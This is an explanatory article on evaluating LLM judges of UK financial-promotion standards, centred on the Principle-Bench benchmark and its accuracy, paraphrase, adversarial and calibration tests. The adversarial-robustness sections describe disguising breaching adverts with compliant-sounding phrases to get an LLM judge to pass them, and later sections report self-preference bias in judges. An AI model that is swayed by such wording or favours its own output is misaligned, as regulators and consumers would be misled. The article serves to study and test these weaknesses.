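# Testing LLM judges of regulatory standards such as "fair" and "not misleading"

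## Regulatory standards, LLM judges and the four tests

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to produce text. An LLM judge is a large language model that reads a document and returns a verdict or a score. Developers first used LLM judges to grade the output of other language models. Regulators and firms are starting to use them to decide whether an advertisement or a compliance document meets a legal requirement.

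Many of those requirements are evaluative standards. They require a text or practice to be "fair", "reasonable" or "not misleading", and no single fact settles whether it is. An LLM judge can go wrong on such a standard in several ways. It may disagree with the people whose verdict counts, reverse its verdict when someone merely rewords the text, pass a bad text padded with the right phrases, or state a confidence unrelated to how often it is right. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, proposed testing for all of these together and built Principle-Bench, a set of UK financial promotions, to do it. The four tests measure, in the same order, accuracy, paraphrase robustness, adversarial robustness and calibration.

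### Rules and evaluative standards

According to *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000), a rule attaches a determinate legal result to one or more triggering facts. Korobkin's example is a 65 mph speed limit. Once a radar gun shows 70, only the accuracy of the reading is open to dispute. If the law instead told motorists to drive at a reasonable speed, the dispute would also cover the rain, the traffic, the state of the road and the driver's reason for hurrying.

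Financial regulation contains both kinds of requirement. Black, Hopper and Band (2007), in *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, contrast "bright line" terms such as "within two business days" with evaluative ones such as "fair" and "suitable". Regulators often call a broad evaluative requirement a principle. The best-known British example is *COBS 4.2*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. It requires a firm to ensure that every communication and financial promotion (roughly, an advert or other invitation to invest) is fair, clear and not misleading.

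Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, distinguishes rules from principles by how they operate. A rule applies all-or-nothing, while a court weighs a principle against other principles. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply, both for people working out what they may do and for whoever later decides whether they complied. LLM judges are appealing because they promise to make standards cheaper to apply.

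The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why legal rules always leave some cases to be decided as they arise. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gives the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and a dictionary cannot settle the question. Hart calls this uncertainty "open texture" and gives two reasons for it. The first is that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. The second is that their aim is unsettled in cases they have not foreseen. Because they did not foresee the toy car, they have not decided how much quiet they would give up for the child's pleasure.

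Most cases under an evaluative standard fall in the fringe. Hart's example is a duty to charge a "fair rate". A rate so high that it holds the public to ransom is clearly unfair, and a rate so low that nobody would run the service clearly defeats the purpose, but real disputes are seldom about such extremes. For rates in between, Hart writes, the authority has to strike a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests, because it cannot proceed as if there were one uniquely correct answer.

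That is a problem for testing an LLM judge, because a test needs correct answers. The verdict that a test treats as correct is its reference label, which may come from experts, lay people or the test's author. At Hart's extremes a reference label is close to a fact, but in the middle it is somebody's choice, and other competent people may choose differently. Decided cases shrink the middle. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes the philosopher John Horty's account, in which each precedent ranks some reasons above others. If a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because the danger its speed poses to walkers outweighs its recreational use, a later court must treat a motorised scooter with the same features the same way. The question stays open for an ambulance, because it involves a reason that no earlier court weighed.

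*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) sets out why regulators accept this uncertainty, drawing on papers from the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor. Detailed rules had failed to stop firms from mis-selling retail products. Broad requirements last longer in a market that changes quickly, and senior managers and small firms can actually read them. A thick rulebook also draws attention to the letter of the rules and away from their purpose. This allows "creative compliance", which means obeying a rule in form while defeating its purpose. Black and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that firms must execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. A firm that wants more time can bundle small orders into a large one, but it can't avoid a duty to treat customers fairly in this way because that duty has no such threshold.

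Critics, especially lawyers, object that principles leave firms uncertain, because firms cannot predict how a regulator will read a principle and may learn what it required only after the event. Others say that principles let firms get away with the bare minimum. Principles-based regulation lost much of its political support after the financial crisis, though the "fair, clear and not misleading" duty is still in the FCA's rulebook. *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) traces this decline. Black and colleagues answer the objection about certainty with an argument that bears directly on machine judgement. They argue that a requirement is certain when the regulator, the firm and the court all understand it the same way, whatever its level of detail.

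An LLM judge adds another reader to that circle, and its reading of "fair" may not match the others'. Principles also resist creative compliance only if whoever applies them looks past the wording to the substance. If an LLM judge reacts to reassuring phrases instead, firms can again benefit from creative compliance.

### An advert that satisfies the checklist

Consider an invented advert for an invented cryptoasset:

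> Harbour Coin has paid its holders 11% a year for three years running. Why settle for 2% at the bank? Join 40,000 savers today.

The standard UK risk warning appears in full underneath. Taylor Wessing's *UK rules on promoting cryptoassets* reproduces the warning, which begins, "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest." Suppose also that every figure in the advert is true. However, the issuer paid the 11% in newly created coins, and the coin's price fell by 60% over the same three years. A customer who put in £1,000 at the start and kept every payment now holds coins worth about £547.

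A program that checks rules would pass this advert because the warning is there and the numbers are right. But a reader would falsely think Harbour Coin is a savings account with a very good rate, because the advert compares it with a bank, uses the word "savers" and says nothing about the price. In the FCA's rules for pensions dashboards, guidance in *PDCOB 4.2 General principles applicable to all communications* tells firms to consider whether leaving out a relevant fact could make a communication misleading. Sarkar also starts from the observation that a promotion can contain every required disclaimer and still mislead as a whole, which is why firms use a language model where a checklist fails.

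### What an LLM judge receives and returns

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe LLM judges with a general scheme from a survey by Li and colleagues. The judge receives a criterion and an item to evaluate, sometimes with a reference answer, and it may see items singly, in pairs or in a list. It returns a result, such as a label or a score, and often an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For a regulatory standard, the criterion is the text of the standard and the item is the document under review. In Sarkar's set-up, the prompt also included a full set of examples of compliant and non-compliant wording. The judge returns a verdict ("compliant" or "breach"), a reason in ordinary prose, and a confidence score.

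The model produces all of this by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next fragment of text and selecting one. Sarkar ran the judge at "temperature 0", which makes the model select the most probable fragment each time, so repeated runs mostly agree. The written reason is generated in the same way and is not a log of a calculation. The confidence figure may be a number the model writes out, or the developer may take it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "compliant" and "breach". Either way, nothing in the process ensures that verdicts at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, note that language models' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy, usually because it is too high.

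Confidence matters in practice because errors in it send the wrong cases to human reviewers. Sarkar's benchmark treats the output as a probability of compliance between 0 and 1. It escalates any promotion whose probability falls below a chosen threshold, which means passing the case to a human reviewer instead of accepting the judge's verdict.

Two limits apply before any testing begins. First, a judge given only the text of the Harbour Coin advert can respond to the comparison with a bank, but it cannot find out that the price fell 60%. An expert may label the advert "misleading" because of that fall, and the judge's error would then be stronger evidence that the developer supplied too little information than that the model misunderstands the standard. Second, writing the standard into the prompt does not guarantee that the judge applies it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments by Hu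 and colleagues in which models often followed their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and conflated separate criteria.

Linna and Linna go further, arguing that words like "reasonable" are especially hard for language models because no reference material covers every context and nobody can break the word down into a fixed list of factors. Giving the model more documents to search would not fix that. Their argument is based on the nature of such clauses, and only measurement can show how much it matters for a particular model.

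### Accuracy and the measures around it

Take 100 invented promotions. According to the reference labels, 50 comply with the standard and 50 breach it. An LLM judge gives the right verdict on 80 of them and states 99% confidence every time; call it the overconfident judge. Suppose its 20 errors divide like this:

| | Reference label: breach | Reference label: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge returns "breach" | 35 true positives (TP) | 5 false positives (FP) |
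| Judge returns "compliant" | 15 false negatives (FN) | 45 true negatives (TN) |

"Positive" here means "breach", since regulators look for breaches. Four common measures can be calculated directly from the table, where N is the total number of cases.

| Measure | Formula | What it tells | Overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | Share of all verdicts that match the label | 80/100 = 0.80 |
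| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged texts that really are breaches | 35/40 = 0.875 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of breaches that the judge flags | 35/50 = 0.70 |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of breaches that the judge passes | 15/50 = 0.30 |

Some studies combine precision and recall into a single figure, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum (0.78 here). Precision, recall and F1 all change if the tester counts "compliant" as the positive verdict, so a reader has to check which verdict a study treats as positive. Accuracy stays the same. With 100 cases, an estimated accuracy of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

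Half of these invented promotions breach the standard. In real use the base rate, the share of all cases that actually breach it, may be far lower, and precision falls with it. If the same judge screens 1,000 adverts of which 50 are in breach, it still catches 70% of the breaches (35 adverts) and wrongly flags 10% of the compliant adverts (95). About a quarter of the 130 adverts flagged for the reviewer are breaches. A program that passed every advert would score 0.95 for accuracy while catching no breaches.

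Cohen's kappa corrects for that sort of empty success. It compares the observed agreement between two raters, p, with the agreement e that chance would produce if each rater kept their own mix of verdicts but handed them out at random:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

The overconfident judge returns "breach" 40% of the time and "compliant" 60%, and the labels are split evenly between the two. Chance agreement is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance. Researchers also calculate kappa between two judges or two people, where it measures the raters' agreement but doesn't show whether either is right.

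All of these measures depend on where the tester draws the line between a pass and a fail. The AUC (area under the curve) does without the line. It is the probability that the judge gives a random compliant case a higher compliance score than a random non-compliant one, with ties counting half:

AUC = (pairs with the compliant case higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The 50 compliant and 50 non-compliant promotions form 2,500 pairs. The overconfident judge gives only two scores, 0.99 for texts it passes and 0.01 for texts it flags. The compliant promotion scores higher in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and 850 pairs tie. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 2,000/2,500 = 0.80. A judge can have a high AUC and poor accuracy. If a judge scored every compliant promotion at 0.45 and every breach at 0.30, its AUC would be 1, but with a pass mark of 0.5 it would fail all 100 promotions and be right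 on half.

These figures can be no more reliable than the labels behind them. Chehbouni and colleagues show how loose the labels can be even for the fluency of a summary, which is easier to define than fairness. Studies that tested LLM judges on the same well-known benchmark gave the judges different definitions of fluency, or none, and used different rating scales from the human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite Elangovan and colleagues, who found that when human raters are very unsure, a judge's correlation with them can look higher than it should.

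### Rewording, disguise and the unchanged verdict

The test of paraphrase robustness changes the wording, keeps the meaning, and looks for changes in the verdict. An item paraphrase rewords the text under judgement. An instruction paraphrase leaves that text alone and rewords the question or the standard in the prompt. For either kind the simplest measure is

paraphrase agreement = pairs with the same verdict before and after / all pairs

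Sarkar uses a slightly different test, which measures how much accuracy survives when a model rewrites promotions to share at most five content words with any example in the prompt. This guards against a judge that merely matches vocabulary. But accuracy can stay the same even when many verdicts change. Suppose the overconfident judge is right on 80 of 100 original promotions and on 80 of their paraphrases, but its 20 errors fall on different promotions each time. Accuracy is unchanged, but paraphrase agreement is only 0.60 because the verdict changed on 40 promotions, and the firms behind those promotions would have good reason to complain.

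Adversarial robustness concerns wording that someone has chosen in order to obtain the wrong verdict. A tester might take promotions that breach the standard and add phrases that sound compliant, leaving the offer itself as it was. The measure is

deception rate = adversarially worded cases with the wrong verdict / all adversarially worded cases

A lower deception rate is better. The rate needs a baseline, because the judge may have been wrong about some of the texts before the tester changed them. Suppose the tester disguises all 50 breaches and the overconfident judge passes 36, a deception rate of 0.72. The judge had already passed 15 of those promotions in their plain form, an error rate of 0.30. If the tester disguises only the 35 breaches that the judge had caught, and the judge now passes 21 of them, the deception rate is 0.60 and is due entirely to the added phrases.

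Both tests assume that the correct verdict is the same for the altered text as for the original, which is easy to accept too quickly. If the alteration changes the correct verdict, the tests penalize a judge for correctly changing its verdict.

The assumption is usually safe for a rule, because a promotion either carries the warning or does not, however the rest is worded. Evaluative standards are different because they often govern wording too. Rewriting a plain sentence about fees in technical language leaves the facts the same, but the promotion may no longer be "clear". Moving the risk warning from the first line to the last may change a reader's overall impression. Paraphrasing the instruction carries the same risk. "Would this advert deceive a careful investor?" sets a standard that is easier for a firm to meet than "Is this advert misleading?", although the two look like versions of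 one question.

The problem is more acute with added phrases. Adding "this is a fair and balanced offer" to the Harbour Coin advert changes nothing of substance, but adding "we accept only customers who can afford to lose their whole investment" introduces a factual claim. If the claim is true, the firm is treating its customers better than before, and a judge with only the text cannot tell whether it is true. The tester can check the assumption by asking people to label the altered texts without seeing the originals. Sarkar did not do this. The altered promotions in Principle-Bench keep their verdicts by design, under a scoring guide that Sarkar fixed in advance, and no outside annotator confirmed the labels.

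### Calibration and Platt scaling

A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the cases into groups by stated confidence, for example 50–60%, 60–70% and so on. Within each group the tester takes the gap between the average confidence c and the share of correct verdicts a, and then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases n in its group:

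ECE = Σ (n / N) × |a − c|

For the overconfident judge, all 100 promotions fall into one group, where the average confidence is 0.99 and the share correct is 0.80, so its ECE is 0.19.

Platt scaling is a way to repair such figures without touching the model. The tester takes some labelled cases and fits an S-shaped curve that turns the raw compliance score r into a better probability s:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × r + b)))

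Here a sets the steepness of the curve and b shifts it sideways. The fitting procedure picks the pair that makes the known labels most probable. Of the 60 promotions that the overconfident judge scored at 0.99, 45 were compliant, and of the 40 that it scored at 0.01, 5 were. The fitted curve, with a about 3.11 and b about −1.98, turns 0.99 into 0.75 and 0.01 into 0.125, which are the shares of compliant promotions in the two groups. On these cases the ECE drops from 0.19 to 0. Every verdict stays the same, so accuracy remains 0.80.

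The tester should measure the improvement on cases that were not used to fit the curve, since a curve will always suit the cases it was fitted to. A small fitting set can also produce a badly wrong curve. Sarkar fitted curves on 20 promotions. For one of the simpler methods that the benchmark compares with LLM judges, the raw scores all lay between 0.476 and 0.522, and the fitted steepness was about −773. The minus sign means that the curve gave lower probabilities to texts with higher scores.

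### Why one test cannot stand in for another

Two worthless judges could also assess the same 100 promotions. One returns "compliant" for every text and the other returns "breach" for every text, both with a stated confidence of 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Paraphrase agreement | Deception rate on disguised breaches | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "compliant", 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
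| Always "breach", 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Right on 80, always 99% | 0.80 | 0.60 | unknown | unknown | 0.19 |
| Right on 80, after Platt scaling | 0.80 | 0.60 | unknown | unknown | 0 |

The judge that always returns "breach" gets a perfect result on three of the four tests, all except accuracy. Rewording never changes its verdict, it catches every breach however well disguised, and its stated confidence of 50% matches how often it is right. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that research on LLM judges had concentrated on consistency, across repeated runs and small changes to the prompt, and had paid less attention to whether the judges measure the right thing. The two constant judges show that a judge can be perfectly consistent without doing so.

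Ranking the judges by calibration alone would put both constant judges ahead of the overconfident one, which is the most useful of the three. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for compliant, 0 for breach), ranks them correctly. Each constant judge scores 0.25, the overconfident judge about 0.20, and the same judge after Platt scaling about 0.16. Because the Brier score combines accuracy with calibration, a poor score does not show which of the two needs fixing.

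The "unknown" entries matter more for a regulator. A judge's accuracy on 100 ordinary promotions puts no limit on how it performs on other promotions. The overconfident judge might catch every disguised breach or pass them all, and its accuracy would be 0.80 either way. Even an accuracy of 1.00 would not show which it does. The tests do constrain one another in places. For example, a judge that is right on every original and every paraphrase must also have perfect paraphrase agreement. But that only helps once the judge has been tested on the altered texts.

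Calibration depends just as much on the cases used to fit or measure it. In a market where 5% of adverts breach the standard, the always-"compliant" judge is right 95% of the time but still gives 50% confidence, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.45. Platt scaling doesn't protect against disguised breaches either. After scaling, the overconfident judge gives 75% confidence to each text it passes, and three in four of the ordinary promotions it passes do comply. If the texts are all breaches reworded to get through, every pass is wrong, but the judge's confidence is still 75%.

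## UK financial promotions: accuracy, paraphrase and calibration on ordinary cases

Principle-Bench, which the independent researcher Sarkar released in August 2026, contains 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets. There are 100 ordinary promotions, 30 paraphrases, 28 promotions with phrases inserted to cause a wrong verdict, and 10 that are close to the line between a pass and a breach. Each promotion falls under one of two FCA standards. On the ordinary promotions, the main LLM judge's accuracy was 0.96 for "fair, clear and not misleading" and 0.74 for the Consumer Duty.

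### The two standards in the FCA Handbook

Sarkar cites the first standard as COBS 4.5A.3R, but that paragraph does not contain the words "fair, clear and not misleading". The FCA's *COBS 4.5A Communicating with clients* applies to business under MiFID, an EU directive on investment services that the UK carried into its own rules, and to two related categories of business. Paragraph 4.5A.3R, headed "General requirements", requires the firm to give its name, indicate the risks fairly and prominently wherever it mentions benefits, print those risks at least as large as the main text, and write so that the average recipient is likely to understand.

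The general duty to be fair, clear and not misleading is in COBS 4.2.1R, which the FCA's guidance on cryptoasset promotions cites for its core requirement. It is easy to cite COBS 4.5A.3R by mistake because, according to the FCA's *The MiFID Organisational Regulation* (2025), that rule restates part of an article that was headed "Fair, clear and not misleading information requirements".

The wrong citation probably had little effect on the scores, because the labels depend on Sarkar's own scoring guide. The guide divides the standard into four clusters: fee clarity, language accessibility, fairness of presentation and balance of risk. All four fit the general duty at least as well as they fit the list. But the 0.96 is not evidence that a language model can apply COBS 4.5A.3R itself, because a judge that receives plain text cannot check the font size the rule requires.

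The Consumer Duty rests on Principle 12 in the FCA's *PRIN Principles for Businesses* (2025): "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." The FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations* limits what Principle 12 requires to three obligations. A firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives.

These obligations cover a product's design, terms, sale and support as well as its marketing, and an advert shows only the marketing. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.1 Application and purpose* allows for this by treating the more detailed rules on products, price and customer support as likely to have "limited relevance" to a firm whose only activity under the Duty is communicating or approving promotions. Yet Principle-Bench's four clusters for the Duty are appropriateness, fee fairness, loss capacity and ongoing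 duty. Whether a fee is fair, or whether the firm looks after its customers later, depends largely on facts outside the advert. A judge with only the advert has to rely on the firm's claims about those facts, so the Duty set was always likely to be harder.

The Duty also covers less of the current cryptoasset market than the requirement to be fair, clear and not misleading. Firms that have only an anti-money-laundering registration and communicate their own promotions must meet that requirement, but the law firm Reed Smith (2023) notes that the Duty does not apply to them. A new cryptoasset regime comes into force on 25 October 2027, according to the hedge fund association AIMA's *FCA publishes final rules for the new UK cryptoasset regime* (2026). The gap should then narrow, because the FCA's final rules will make most firms carrying on regulated cryptoasset activities subject to the Duty.

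### How the promotions got their labels

Sarkar began with a scoring guide for each standard. Each guide gives criteria on a scale of 1 to 5 for every cluster, and a rule for when to escalate. Sarkar tagged the guides in a version-control repository before labelling anything, so the order of the entries shows that the criteria came first.

Each promotion started from one of 22 short summaries of public FCA material. The summaries drew on formal guidance, letters to chief executives about cryptoasset promotions, examples the FCA had published, and decisions of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints.

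The language model gpt-oss:120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, then wrote the promotions. Each prompt contained a summary, a channel, a product, an audience and a target verdict. For example, a prompt might have asked for a non-compliant social media post about a new coin, aimed at first-time investors. The model was not allowed to copy the example phrases that the judge and the other methods would see later. The target verdict became each promotion's reference label.

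The label records what the model was told to write. If the model was told to write a compliant promotion but overstated the returns, the label would still be "compliant", and a judge that flagged the overstatement would be marked wrong. Sarkar also describes the labels as assigned under the scoring guide, but nobody else checked them. Fixing the guide in advance prevents the criteria from being adjusted after the scores are seen, but it doesn't show that the FCA would reach the same verdicts.

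This way of writing promotions probably also favours clear cases. A model told to write a breach is likely to write an obvious one, whereas real disputes under a standard like "fair" mostly concern the middle ground that Hart described. Only the 10 boundary promotions were deliberately placed there, and the accuracy figures come from the other, easier material. Sarkar used the boundary promotions to see how the number escalated grows as the threshold rises, and found that every method began escalating more than half of them at a threshold between 0.45 and 0.55. Sarkar acknowledges that 10 promotions allow only a rough check.

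### Keyword counts, embeddings and CECA

Sarkar compared the LLM judge with keyword counting, which many firms use now, and with three embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The three models, MiniLM, BGE and mxbai, produce lists of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers.

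All four simpler methods feed into a scorer of Sarkar's own design, CECA (Calibrated Exemplar-Cluster Assessment). An exemplar is one of the example phrases, and every cluster has some compliant and some non-compliant ones. CECA first works out a score ρ for each cluster:

ρ = σ(average similarity to compliant exemplars − average similarity to non-compliant exemplars)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then takes a weighted average over the clusters, with weights w, to get the raw score r:

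r = Σ (w × ρ) / Σ w

Platt scaling turns r into the compliance probability s. Because all of this is a fixed formula, anyone can delete one exemplar e, run the calculation again and read off exactly what that exemplar contributed:

Δ = s − s without e

Suppose an advert has similarities of 0.62 and 0.58 to a cluster's two compliant exemplars, and an average similarity of 0.48 to its non-compliant ones. The difference between the averages is 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12, which gives ρ = 0.530. If this were the only cluster and the fitted curve had a = 20 and b = −10, the compliance probability would be 0.65. Without the first exemplar, the difference falls to 0.10, ρ to 0.525 and the probability to 0.62. The first exemplar therefore adds about 0.02 to the probability, and the advert passes with or without it.

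A firm that thinks an exemplar is unfair can dispute it, and the regulator can see what the result would have been without it. An LLM judge's written reason doesn't allow this. Averaging also limits the effect of any single exemplar. If an exemplar's list of numbers shifts by a distance ε, ρ changes by at most ε / 4n, where n is the number of exemplars on its side of the cluster.

Sarkar tested these contributions on all 100 ordinary promotions by removing the exemplar with the largest contribution. With keyword counts, the probability moved by 0.018 on average, ten times as much as when a random exemplar was removed, and the verdict flipped on 4% of promotions (95% interval 1% to 8%). With MiniLM, the probability moved by 0.0045 on average, 2.3 times as much as when a random exemplar was removed, and no verdict flipped. The calculation finds the exemplars that matter most, but no single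 exemplar decided the verdict on at least 96% of promotions, so a firm usually can't attribute its advert's failure to one exemplar.

CECA's accuracy is a more serious problem. Its explanations are exact, but its verdicts on the ordinary promotions are hardly better than chance. The ECE figures were calculated after Platt scaling.

| Method | "Fair, clear and not misleading": accuracy (95% interval) | AUC | ECE | Consumer Duty: accuracy (95% interval) | AUC | ECE |
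|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword counting | 0.52 (0.38–0.66) | 0.70 | 0.108 | 0.54 (0.40–0.68) | 0.81 | 0.196 |
| MiniLM | 0.50 (0.36–0.64) | 0.42 | 0.329 | 0.50 (0.36–0.64) | 0.61 | 0.128 |
| BGE | 0.50 (0.36–0.64) | 0.18 | 0.132 | 0.50 (0.36–0.64) | 0.54 | 0.109 |
| mxbai | 0.50 (0.36–0.64) | 0.20 | 0.249 | 0.50 (0.36–0.64) | 0.17 | 0.106 |
| LLM judge | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.74 (0.62–0.87) | 0.98 | 0.096 |

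All three embedding models have an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 on both standards. A judge that gives every promotion the same verdict gets exactly those figures when half the labels are "compliant" and half are "breach". The embedding models are in effect constant judges, partly because CECA's formula uses the difference between two average similarities, which is small, and σ turns small numbers into scores near 0.5. MiniLM's narrow band of raw scores, which led to the fitted steepness of −773, corresponds to differences of no more than about 0.1 in either direction.

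Some of the AUCs are well below 0.5, so the model usually scored the breach above the compliant promotion. One likely reason is that embeddings capture a text's topic better than its claims. An advert that explains the risk of loss and one that dismisses it use much the same vocabulary.

The LLM judge was therefore compared with weak baselines, and outperforming them is little evidence that it is good. A classifier trained on labelled promotions would have been a harder test. The judge was also slower, taking about 20 seconds per promotion against 0.007 seconds for keyword counting, though some of the delay came from a shared, rate-limited connection.

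### Nearly the right order, the wrong cut-off

The LLM judge's intervals for the two standards, 0.90 to 1.00 and 0.62 to 0.87, do not overlap, so chance in the choice of promotions is unlikely to explain the gap. The intervals do not account for wrong labels. They also seem to rest on more promotions than Sarkar describes. Sarkar set aside 20 of the 100 ordinary promotions for fitting and describes all results as coming from the other 80, or about 40 for each standard. But no whole number of correct verdicts out of 40 gives keyword counting's accuracy of 0.54, while 27 out of 50 does, and the widths of the intervals also fit 50. The accuracy figures therefore probably include the 20 fitting cases. This matters little for the language model, which learned nothing from those cases, but it could overstate the accuracy of any method whose cut-off the fitting influenced.

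On the Consumer Duty, the judge's AUC is 0.98 but its accuracy is only 0.74. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a badly placed cut-off lowers only accuracy. For example, a judge might score ten compliant promotions between 0.85 and 0.95, five breaches between 0.60 and 0.75, and another five breaches below 0.30. Every compliant promotion scores above every breach, so the AUC is 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the judge would pass 15 promotions, five of them wrongly, for an accuracy of 0.75. A cut-off of 0.80 would classify all 20 correctly.

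The judge's F1 of 0.80 on the Duty suggests the same kind of error. With evenly split labels, an F1 of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.74 mean that the judge was right on almost all the positive cases and wrong on about half of the negative ones. If "compliant" is the positive label, as would be natural for a compliance score, the errors are breaches that the judge marked compliant.

A better cut-off would recover most of the loss. With between 40 and 50 usable promotions, an AUC of 0.98 means only about ten of roughly 500 pairs are in the wrong order. Whichever pairs these are, some cut-off would give the right verdict on about nine promotions in ten. The tester would have to choose that cut-off using other labelled promotions, and it would stop working if the scores on real adverts were spread differently.

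A compliance team could use the Duty scores as they are to set the order in which it reads promotions, lowest score first. But if it relied on the judge's verdicts, it would let through about half of the breaches, on the likelier reading of the F1.

The judge also scored each cluster separately, and Sarkar measured how well each cluster's score alone separates compliant promotions from breaches. Seven of the eight AUCs lie between 0.92 and 0.99, but the AUC for language accessibility is 0.67. This lower figure does not necessarily reflect a fault in the judge, because Sarkar compared each score with the verdict on the whole promotion, and an advert in plain English can still mislead.

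### Calibration and paraphrase

Before Platt scaling, the LLM judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.22 and 0.27. Sarkar attributes this to scores bunched towards 0 and 1, and concludes that a regulator can't read the raw scores as probabilities. After scaling, the ECE on promotions not used to fit the scaling fell to 0.04 for "fair, clear and not misleading" and to 0.10 for the Consumer Duty.

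These figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 0.96. A judge that is right 96% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.04 on average, because confidence stops at 1, so overconfidence in those verdicts cannot produce an ECE of 0.22 or more. The most likely explanation is that Sarkar took the verdicts from the scaled scores. Platt scaling can change verdicts as well as confidence, since the shift b determines which raw score becomes 0.5. If so, the scaling set the cut-off well for the first standard and badly for the Duty, perhaps because 20 promotions were too few to set it reliably.

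The improvement in ECE is large enough to take seriously, but the final figures are imprecise. A perfectly calibrated judge that gave ten verdicts at 80% confidence would on average show a gap of about 0.10 between its confidence and its accuracy, just by chance. The LLM judge's ECE of 0.096 on the Duty also doesn't distinguish it from mxbai, which reached 0.106 while giving every promotion the same verdict.

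The evidence on paraphrase is even more limited. Sarkar found that the LLM judge held up best, together with a cascade that uses it only when keyword counting gives an uncertain result. The embedding models were already at chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. But 30 paraphrases leave about 15 for each standard, so one changed verdict moves accuracy by nearly seven points. The limit of five shared words applies to the exemplars and not to the promotion being reworded, so a paraphrase could stay close to its original. The test guards against vocabulary matching, as intended, but it is much weaker evidence that a firm would get the same verdict after rewriting its advert.

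Sarkar also ran a second judge, kimi-k2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On the Duty, Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.49 for the original promotions and 0.76 for the paraphrases. Rewording should not raise agreement, so the rise may be chance, given so few cases, or the paraphrases may have been easier to judge.

### How far the labels can carry the result

The model that wrote the promotions was also the main judge, and language models tend to favour their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found this bias in all eight judges, which ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same bias in judges that score against written criteria, which is closer to the judges' task in Principle-Bench. It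 finds that the bias depends strongly on whether the judge recognises the text as its own.

Some apparent favouritism may be error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and would do the same for another model's wrong answer. After a correction for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although they accounted for 89.6% of the total effect.

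The overlap between writer and judge could raise or lower the scores in Principle-Bench. Because gpt-oss:120b wrote both the breaches and the compliant promotions, a bias towards its own prose would lead it to pass both. That would lower accuracy and leave the ranking mostly intact, as happened on the Duty. But the writer and judge also share a standard for what a compliant advert looks like, which would raise accuracy by making the judge more likely to classify each promotion as intended.

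The second judge, kimi-k2.6, helps to separate these possibilities for the first standard. Its kappa with the main judge on the original promotions was 0.85, which means that, with evenly split verdicts, the two agreed on about 93% of them. Since the main judge was wrong on only 4%, kimi-k2.6 must have matched the labels on roughly 88% or more. So a different model can largely recover the intended verdicts for "fair, clear and not misleading". On the Duty, the kappa of 0.49 means that the judges disagreed on about a quarter of the ordinary promotions. Either judge or the labels could be wrong in those cases.

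The accuracy figures are somewhat high because Sarkar left out the 7% to 16% of ordinary promotions for which the main judge returned an answer in a broken format. Counting each of these as an error would lower accuracy to between 0.81 and 0.89 on the first standard and between 0.62 and 0.69 on the Duty. That is stricter than real use requires, since a firm could ask again or pass the case to a person. But if the judge broke the format more often on difficult promotions, the remaining ones were easier than the full set.

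The results also cover only one prompt and one model. OpenAI released gpt-oss:120b in August 2025, and much stronger models were available by late 2026. A newer judge might well score higher on the Duty, but a higher score against the same labels would show only that it was better at predicting what gpt-oss:120b had been told to write.

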